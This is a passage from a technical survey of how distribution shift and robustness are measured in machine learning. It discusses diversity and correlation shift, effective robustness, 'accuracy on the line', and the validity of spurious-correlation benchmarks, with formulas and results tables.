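Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure the shift in a dataset without reference to any particular model's errors. They distinguish features that determine the label, such as the shape of an aeroplane, from features that don't, such as its colour. Among the latter, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the features that occur in only one of the two environments and $\mathcal{T}$ the features that occur in both. Then

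$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

*Diversity shift*, $D_{\text{div}}$, measures how much of the data in each environment has features that the other lacks. *Correlation shift*, $D_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the link between shared features and the label changes. The square root in its formula gives little weight to features that are rare in either environment. Both measures range from 0 to 1. If no training picture is a sketch and every test picture is, the diversity shift in style is 1. If red and green are equally common in both environments, and colour matches the class in 90% of training pictures but 10% of test pictures, the correlation shift in colour is 0.8. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate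 shift, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable linked to both the features and the label.

Nobody observes the features in these formulas directly, so Ye and colleagues estimate them:

1. Take equally large labelled samples from the training and test environments, reweighted if necessary so that each class is equally common in both.
2. Train a network to tell which environment an example came from, given the picture and its label. To do this well, the network has to extract features whose joint distribution with the label differs between the environments.
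3. Estimate how common each region of feature space is in each environment.
4. Assign regions that are almost empty in one environment to $\mathcal{S}$ and the rest to $\mathcal{T}$.
5. Approximate the two integrals by sampling, using Bayes' theorem to get $p(y \mid z)$.

They tested the estimates on versions of Colored MNIST. When they changed the setting that links colour to class from 0.1 to 0.9 (a true correlation shift of 0.8, if the setting is a probability), the estimated correlation shift was 0.67. It was 0.18 for a change from 0.1 to 0.3, and 0 for no change. When they coloured the test digits blue instead, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the estimated correlation shift was 0. The method therefore identified the type of shift and ranked the sizes correctly, though it probably understates large correlation shifts. The earth mover's distance, a standard distance between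 distributions, barely changed across the correlation tests.

Most of the datasets they measured contain mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates PACS, the camera-trap pictures and Camelyon17, while correlation shift dominates Colored MNIST. Surprisingly, they also found a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set whose pictures look much the same to a person.

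### Whether rankings change with the shift

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 alternatives on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. For each method and dataset they ran three random searches of 20 hyperparameter settings. A method scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above ERM's standard error bar, −1 if below, and 0 otherwise. The table shows part of the results. RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most during training, MMD makes feature distributions similar across domains, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between domains.

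| Accuracy (%) | PACS | Camera traps | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score, diversity | Score, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 | 0 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 43.6 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 38.3 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | +2 | −1 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 40.7 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | −1 | +1 |
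| IRM | 81.1 | 42.0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | −1 | 0 |

No method had a positive score on both groups of datasets, so by this measure the ranking changed with the shift. But the scores are crude. MMD's score rises as much for a 0.2-point gain on PACS as it falls for a 4.3-point deficit on the camera traps, and its average over the four diversity datasets is below ERM's. VREx and group DRO have positive correlation scores only because of Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, which consist of real photographs, no method beat ERM by much more than two points. The table is good evidence that IRM and VREx help with a reversed colour cue in a toy dataset, but weak evidence that any of these methods handles correlation shift in general.

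Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, built the shifts themselves, which makes the comparison cleaner. For each of six image datasets they chose one attribute as the label and another as the nuisance, for example shape and colour. The test data contained all combinations equally often. The training data differed from this in one of three ways:

- Under *spurious correlation*, label and nuisance went together in nearly all examples.
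- Under *low-data drift*, some values of the nuisance were rare.
- Under *unseen data shift*, some values were missing altogether.

They compared 19 methods, with five random seeds per setting, and trained more than 85,000 models.

The best method depended on the shift. Learned augmentation, which uses a network called CycleGAN to change a picture's nuisance attribute while keeping the rest, did best most consistently under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift and was among the best under unseen data shift. This makes sense, since learned augmentation can turn red shapes blue only if its network has seen both colours.

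Knowing the type of shift narrows the choice of method but doesn't settle it, because the ranking also changed between datasets with the same type of shift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining worked best on the synthetic datasets, augmentation or DANN on Camelyon17, and a different network architecture on iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, perhaps because colour carries information about the tissue. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method generalized perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to recognize colour, but not every method generalized perfectly to unseen colours when the task was to recognize shape.

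Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Wiles and colleagues conclude that there has been progress over ERM. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because most of the gains that Wiles and colleagues found came from pretraining and augmentation, while methods designed for domain generalization brought limited improvements. Pretraining also adds a large amount of outside data, so its advantage over a network trained from scratch isn't due to the method alone.

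In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets on income, health insurance, mobility, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They ran 22 methods with 200 hyperparameter settings each, and used Cai and colleagues' decomposition to find the cause of each loss of accuracy. The last column below gives the share of variation in target accuracy, across all methods and settings, explained by accuracy on the original population.

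| Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Due to changed relation | Target accuracy explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
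| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

The ranking of methods varied substantially between these settings. Where the relation between input and label changed, accuracy on the original population predicted accuracy on the target poorly. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since the taxi shift consists entirely of a change in that relation but still has a higher figure than the accident shift.

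Liu and colleagues picked these targets to cover a range of shifts, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. To measure that, they analysed 169 pairs of populations with losses above 8 points. A changed relation was the main cause in most of them (80% according to the paper's introduction, 87.2% according to a later section). They attribute this to how much tables leave out. A census record doesn't describe the local economy, for example, whereas a photograph of a dog usually contains everything needed to recognize the dog. These percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to image benchmarks.

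The same researchers later enlarged the study as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The August 2025 revision covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Accuracy depended more on the underlying model and hyperparameters than on the set of distributions that a robust method guards against. So in tabular data the ranking changes with the shift, but knowing the type of shift has not yet allowed anyone to pick a robust method that reliably wins.

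### Audits based on a causal model

All of these studies vary one or two things at a time. In real photographs, conditions come in combinations. Low light leads a photographer to use a longer exposure and a more sensitive sensor setting, which produces blur and noise together. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2026), propose to write such dependencies down as a causal graph, with an arrow from each factor to the factors it influences, and then to estimate how much each factor affects accuracy. For a factor $V$ and a performance measure $M$, the effect of moving $V$ from $v$ to $v'$ is

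$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid \mathrm{do}(V=v')] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid \mathrm{do}(V=v)].$$

An auditor doesn't need to retake any photographs. The graph shows which other factors to adjust for, and a regression model then predicts accuracy on every picture with $V$ set to each of the two values. The auditor needs labelled pictures from the intended setting and a record of the conditions in which each was taken.

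To check the estimates, the researchers generated ten random graphs, each linking five kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and low contrast. From each graph they produced 50,000 corrupted ImageNet pictures and tested three standard networks on them. They obtained the true effects by setting one corruption directly and generating the pictures again. With the correct graph, the estimates were off by 0.8 to 0.9 points on average, while a corruption caused an average loss of about 5 points.

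The effect of a corruption depended heavily on which other corruptions accompanied it. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, lowered a ResNet-50 network's score by 29.1 points on its own, as in an ImageNet-C test, but by 12.4 points under one graph and 7.0 under another. ResNet-50 was also the most sensitive of the three networks to pixelation on its own, but the least sensitive under one of the graphs. A ranking based on isolated corruptions may therefore not hold when corruptions occur together.

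Drenkow and colleagues also gave the audit graphs that were partly wrong, adding or removing up to one, two or four arrows. Extra arrows increased the average error by at most 0.04 points. Missing arrows increased it by up to 0.44 points when as many as four were missing, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 points across cases. The difference is plausible, because an extra arrow usually leads to an unnecessary adjustment, whereas a missing one can leave out a necessary one.

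This evidence is encouraging but limited. Five factors allow only ten arrows, and these graphs averaged about five, so removing four often left very little. The small errors might mean that the method is robust, or just that the simulated factors were only weakly related. Drenkow and colleagues also tested only wrong arrows, not missing factors, although omitting a condition that nobody recorded seems the more likely mistake in practice. All the data were simulated because public image collections rarely include the camera settings an audit would need.

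### Dependence on features and on target data

The main objection to measuring shifts is that the answer depends on the features used to describe the data. In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose the hard cases are pictures taken at dusk, with 20% error, or at night, with 60%. In training, three quarters of the hard pictures are from dusk, which gives the 30% error in the table. In the target, half of them are, which gives 40%. The relation between picture and label is the same in both. Someone who records the time of day will attribute all 16 points to the mix, while someone who only distinguishes easy from hard will attribute 6 of them to a changed relation.

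In both real cases from Cai and colleagues, whether the relation appeared to change depended on the features used. The changed relation between West Virginia and Maryland came from leaving out education, and the satellite data appeared to contain a changed relation when described with DANN's features but not with ERM's. So "the relation changed" should be read as "the features used here don't explain the loss". The number is still useful when it comes with a list of those features. Repeating the decomposition with an extra feature can also be informative, because if the changed relation disappears, that feature is probably worth adding to the model. Comparisons between two methods are better when they use one fixed description of the data for both, in addition to each method's own features.

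Another objection is that these procedures need data from the target, which someone deploying a model may not have. Researchers who want to explain a result can use the labelled test data that comes with a benchmark, though using it to choose a model is a different matter. A deployer with only unlabelled target pictures can still learn that 60% of cases are now hard, and predict 20% error if nothing else has changed. Discovering the remaining 6 points requires labels, but not very many. With 100 labelled hard cases, the standard error of their error rate is about 5 points, and with 400 it is about 2.5, enough to distinguish 40% from 30%. Liu and colleagues also found that a small labelled sample from the target was very helpful.

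Before any target data exist, a deployer can only reason about which shifts are likely and test the model on simulations of them. A causal graph makes those guesses explicit, so someone who knows the cameras or hospitals involved can correct them.

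## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

A method can raise out-of-distribution accuracy without making a model less sensitive to the shift. A larger network that recognizes more dogs in ordinary photographs will usually recognize more in unusual ones too, because most of what it has learned about dogs applies to both. So a three-point gain on a shifted test may only mean that the model is a better classifier overall. That gain is useful to whoever deploys the model, but it isn't evidence that the model copes better with the shift.

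*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which model A gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but the paper would call A more robust because its accuracy drops by 5 points, compared with 14 for B. The size of the drop isn't a reliable measure by itself, because ordinary models of different accuracy also drop by different amounts. The paper therefore compares each model's accuracy on the shifted data with that of ordinary models that have the same standard accuracy.

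### Effective robustness

The comparison needs a baseline function $\beta$, which predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy $x$:

$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w \operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where expit is the inverse of logit. To find $w$ and $b$, researchers test many baseline models on both datasets, transform the accuracies and fit a straight line. Taori and colleagues use only models without a robustness method or extra training data, since otherwise the line would absorb part of the effect they want to measure. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is its distance above the fit:

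$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ood}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{id}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, so the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1, so the predicted odds under the shift are 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. The table applies this to A, B and two more models.

| Model | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) | Predicted (%) | Effective robustness |
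|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 66.7 | +8.3 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 81.8 | −5.8 |
| C, an ordinary model | 95 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0 |
| C with half its answers replaced by random guesses among ten classes | 52.5 | 50.2 | 35.6 | +14.6 |

The last row shows that a model can be above the line without being worth using. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that mixing a good classifier with random guessing has this effect. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is the change in out-of-distribution accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. For the half-random version of C, it is −40 points. They want a useful method to have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

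The logit scale is used because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In the example, an ordinary model that improves from 50% to 60% in distribution gains 9.5 points on the shifted data, while one that improves from 80% to 90% gains 15.2. A straight line through the raw accuracies at 50% and 80% would predict 83.3% for model C, which gets 90.5%. C would then appear to have about seven points of effective robustness, all of it due to the wrong scale. The probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, serves the same purpose and gives similar results.

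### The 2020 results on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They distinguished between natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures from a different source, and synthetic shifts, such as added noise or adversarial attacks. They fitted the baseline to 78 standard models. Among these models, standard accuracy explained nearly all of the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and 95% on ObjectNet, a test set of objects in varied scenes.

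Most of the 86 models with a robustness method stayed close to the line on these natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and their gains were small. Among models more accurate than a standard ResNet-50, the highest effective robustness the paper highlights on ImageNet-V2 was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000. A network trained on 300 million Google images had 1.1 points, but another trained on the same images had −0.2, so the quantity of data can't fully explain the gains.

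Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. These correlations are low partly because nearly all models were within two points of the ImageNet-V2 line, which leaves little variation to predict. But individual models show the same pattern. One network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when the test pictures had altered saturation, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On neighbouring video frames it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

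The headline result has exceptions. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that counts a model's worst result across several similar video frames. For ResNet-50 models, however, relative robustness on the same test averaged −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still the better choice. Results were more favourable on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on it. "Little or no transfer" is therefore a fair summary of how the methods of 2020 did on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, but it is too strong for natural shifts in general.

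### When accuracy is on the line

Miller and colleagues tested whether the line also exists outside ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. Here are some of the fits on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
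| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. A paper's new method often comes with longer training or better tuning, and either could raise both accuracies without increasing effective robustness.

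They also offer a simple theory of why such a line could exist. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{id}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so this movement barely affects accuracy. What remains is

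$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ood}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{id}}),$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 80% falls to about 72%. They lie on the same line, although one lost slightly more accuracy than the other.

Real pictures aren't round clouds, but the theory is useful because its assumptions suggest where the line should break:

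- **The shift depends on the model.** An attacker picks the direction that hurts a given classifier most. Ordinary models have almost no accuracy under attack whatever their standard accuracy, while adversarially trained ones keep some.
- **The model has information about the shift.** Pretraining data can supply it. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without further training followed a different line. After *fine-tuning*, meaning further training on the task's own data, pretrained models were back on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite pictures, but not for the camera traps.
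- **The noise has a different shape from the data.** Adding equal random noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the pictures gave 0.93.

Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides, fits none of these neatly. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Strong augmentation reduced it, but Miller and colleagues could not fully explain why the spread occurred. Effective robustness isn't meaningful on a dataset like this, because in-distribution accuracy doesn't usefully predict out-of-distribution accuracy, which leaves no baseline to subtract.

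The line can also slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to make the correlation negative. The shape-and-colour example has the same pattern, since the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule on the pooled training domains and far less accurate in the test with 10% agreement. If the baseline models differ in how much they rely on colour, the fitted line slopes downwards and the shape rule lies close to it. The shape rule's effective robustness would then be about zero, although anyone worried about reliance on colour would prefer it. A paper that reports effective robustness should therefore show the fit and list the models used in it. Some researchers argue further that a benchmark on which models lie close to a rising line is misspecified as a test of robustness to spurious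 correlations.

### Models pretrained on different data

Measuring effective robustness requires an in-distribution test, and models trained on different data don't share one. This became a practical problem with CLIP and similar models, which learn from captioned pictures and can then classify a picture by matching it to class names. Earlier studies used ImageNet as the in-distribution test for these models, even though the models had not been trained on it, and reported large effective robustness.

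Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of in-distribution test can reverse which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line when the test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group does relatively badly on the other group's test set, so its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is too low and it appears robust.

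Their solution is to predict from both accuracies at once:

$$\beta(x, y) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b\big).$$

The fit includes models trained on mixtures of the two datasets to cover many combinations of $x$ and $y$. Here is the average effective robustness of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION, another dataset of captioned images.

| Shifted test | Predicted from ImageNet accuracy | Predicted from both accuracies |
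|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Adding a second predictor can never worsen a least-squares fit, so a better fit to the same models would be weak evidence. Testing on models left out of the fit is more convincing. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6 with the second predictor. These models still had 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, and WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, kept 10.2 points on sketches. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

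The meaning of a zero in the right-hand column also depends on the question being asked. LAION probably contains some drawings, so a test set sampled from it would too. Accuracy on that test would then partly measure skill with drawings, and controlling for it would remove some of the advantage on ImageNet-Sketch. That is appropriate for a researcher who wants to know whether the CLIP training method adds anything beyond its data, but someone choosing a model for sketches benefits from the 8.7 points whatever their source.

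The two-test approach requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out models with private training data. It also assumes that the two home tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted test. For very large training sets, it may be unclear whether the "shifted" data are new to the model.

### Tabular foundation models

The same question has come up for *tabular foundation models*, which are networks pretrained on many tables. Given a new table's labelled rows as input, they predict the remaining labels without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine of them on three datasets, covering repayment of home equity loans, lead levels in children's blood, and voter turnout. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model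 scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

The loss under shift ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. Models that Loza and colleagues class as pretrained on real tables had the highest average score on shifted data, about 0.79. But they had the largest average loss, about 0.019, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic tables. Loza and colleagues conclude that the first group's advantage comes from a better fit to in-distribution data rather than from robustness.

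That is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it, because it compares raw losses without fitting a baseline line to ordinary models. Without that line, we can't tell whether a loss of 0.019 is more or less than expected for ordinary models with the same in-distribution score. A line may also not fit tabular data well, since original accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly for several of the shifts in WhyShift.

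The group averages cover different mixes of datasets, because two of the nine models have no results on voter turnout, the dataset with the smallest losses. The paper also places one model, TabFM, in the real-data group while describing its training data as synthetic. The in-distribution test for the loan data has only 278 rows, so a score of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03 even with balanced classes. The paper presents the loan data as its case of label shift, but a pure label shift would leave ROC-AUC unchanged, because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are. Any real loss on the loan data must therefore have another cause. Plotting the nine models against a line fitted to many conventional ones, such as tree ensembles, would be a much better test.

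### Consistency in language models

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that robustness in language models follows from mastering a task, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring it separately. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 versions that differed in wording, number of worked examples, random noise and sampling temperature. Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across all model-dataset pairs.

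Their definition of robustness is different from the one used so far. A model is robust on a question if its 24 answers are all the same:

$$c_i = \mathbf{1}\big[m(x_i^{v}) \equiv m(x_i^{v'}) \ \text{ for all versions } v, v'\big].$$

This formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that calls every film review positive would be perfectly robust, with 50% accuracy if half the reviews are negative. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analyse an older benchmark of table questions, whose own consistency measure has a similar problem. On its financial dataset, the smallest Llama model has a performance of 0.04 but the highest robustness of all 14 models, 0.63. The correlation between performance and robustness on that dataset is about −0.1 with this model and 0.6 without it. They acknowledge in an appendix that consistent failure isn't necessarily robust behaviour, and they report similar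 trends when they count only consistent successes.

Accuracy and consistency are also bound to be related, because a model that answers nearly every version correctly must give nearly the same answers throughout. To allow for this, they calculate how consistent a model would be if it had the same accuracy but its errors on the 24 versions were independent. On film reviews this gives 33% to 54%, while the models reach 81% to 94%. But independence is a weak standard. A confusing review is likely to mislead a model in most versions, so errors cluster, and a model can exceed the calculated figure without any special resistance to rewording.

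The 92.4% also comes largely from differences between datasets, since average performance runs from 97% on film reviews to 45% on graduate-level science questions. It is less informative about two models on the same task, which is the comparison a robustness paper usually makes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models differ by about one point in performance, but the larger is consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, the 22-point gap is unlikely to be chance. In the terms used for image classifiers, this is a large difference in effective robustness, and it would not have shown up in a measurement of performance alone.

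So the result can't be compared directly with those of Taori or Miller and their colleagues. They measured accuracy on new data, whereas these 24 versions contain the same questions with the same correct answers. A model could answer all 24 versions identically and still fail on questions from a different hospital or year. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues exclude strong attacks and changes of meaning from their conclusions. The study is reasonable evidence that models which do very well on a task are less sensitive to small changes in the prompt, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring robustness to distribution shift.

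## Checking that a benchmark can rank methods

A high score on one benchmark is weak evidence for a method if similar benchmarks favour different methods. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that this happens often with benchmarks for spurious correlations. They compared published worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench, a library in which other researchers had run 22 methods under common conditions. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in settings such as grass, rock and water. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer, using balanced groups, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

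Neither benchmark was close enough to its ceiling to explain this. The methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with similar standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

The winner on Waterbirds isn't stable, though. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves with the same procedure, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, came first with 87.0%. Giving rare groups more weight got 86.7%. With three runs per method, a gap of 0.3 points doesn't establish a winner. On NICO++, their best method got 37.8%, which only matched the average of the published results.

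Their NICO++ figures also come in large steps: 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, or 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. This suggests that the worst group has only about 15 test pictures, evaluated in three runs, so a two-point lead could come from one picture in one run. Noise like this usually pulls a correlation towards zero, but with 22 methods it can also produce a modest negative one by chance. Benchmarks probably do disagree, since other pairs show it too, but the DFR result is a fragile example of this.

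### Three tests and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a spurious correlation benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no failure for a method to repair. Different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

The third test needs a measure of similarity. Counting how often the label and the nuisance occur together isn't enough, because a network can't exploit a background that it can't recognize, and has less reason to use one if the birds themselves are easy to tell apart. Ye and colleagues likewise warn that the size of their correlation shift doesn't indicate how hard a dataset is. Bell and colleagues therefore train two models and compare how well they explain the worst group of test data:

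$$K = \log \frac{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{RW}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{ERM}\big)}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the pictures and labels in the worst group (WG). $M_{ERM}$ is an ordinary model, and $M_{RW}$ is the same network trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which penalizes reliance on the nuisance. The reported values are probably averages per picture, because they are so small. If so, a $K$ of 1.32 could mean that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 75% probability and the ERM model gives it 20%, since $\ln(0.75/0.20) = 1.32$. A $K$ near zero means reweighting makes little difference.

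| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's accuracy across groups (points) | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | DFR | 87.8 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | LISA | 87.0 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | Reweighting | 90.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | LISA | 71.1 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | Resampling | 80.0 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | CRT | 78.2 |
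| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | Focal loss | 37.8 |

Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, has the same $K$ as Waterbirds, as it should. On altered versions of Waterbirds, strengthening the link between bird and background or blurring the birds with noise raised $K$, while adding noise to the background lowered it. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97. Scrambling some of the group annotations made $K$ less reliable.

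The low value for NICO++ helps explain why its results disagree with those on Waterbirds. ERM does badly on some groups in NICO++, but not mainly because of a spurious correlation. This fits the dataset's original paper, *NICO++* (2023), which measured less concept shift and more covariate shift in it than in eight other datasets. A method that stops a network from relying on backgrounds therefore can't help much on NICO++.

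ImageNetBG, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes to study backgrounds, fails all three tests. But SubpopBench has no background annotations for it, so the methods use the class labels as groups. If the classes are about equally large, reweighting them hardly changes the training, and $K$ must be near zero no matter how much the network relies on backgrounds. Failing the tests is a good reason not to rank methods on this version of ImageNetBG, but it doesn't show that the backgrounds are harmless.

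The third test is the weakest. Waterbirds and Citybirds get the highest scores on it, but each has a near-copy among the benchmarks it is compared with, which almost guarantees agreement at a $K$ difference of zero. The second test has no clear cutoff. ImageNetBG fails with a spread of 2.2 points between methods, and a dataset of animals and plants passes with 3.0. The spread also includes noise, so a benchmark with a tiny worst group could pass because of noise rather than real differences between methods.

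A benchmark that separates methods at one training-set size may not separate them at another. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a greyscale model scored 82.0% on a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training examples, while IRM scored 72.0% and ERM 69.0%. With 2,000 examples, they scored 93.0%, 91.0% and 90.0%. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from three points to one, about the same as the standard deviations at the larger size.

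### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues advise computing the dataset's $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and using whichever method did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. They compared it with using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with using ReSample, which draws examples from all groups equally often and had the best average over the valid benchmarks.

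| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Closest benchmark | Its best method | ReSample | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays): 87.4 | CBLoss | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds: 74.0 | Reweighting | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds: 88.5 | LISA | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds: 71.1 | LISA | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST: 72.3 | LISA | 80.0 | 75.9 |
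| NICO++ | MetaShift: 35.6 | ReSample | 35.6 | 33.3 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds: 86.7 | Reweighting | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| Dollar Street (household objects) | NICO++: 59.3 | Focal loss | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| Mean | 71.8 | | 72.3 | 71.5 |

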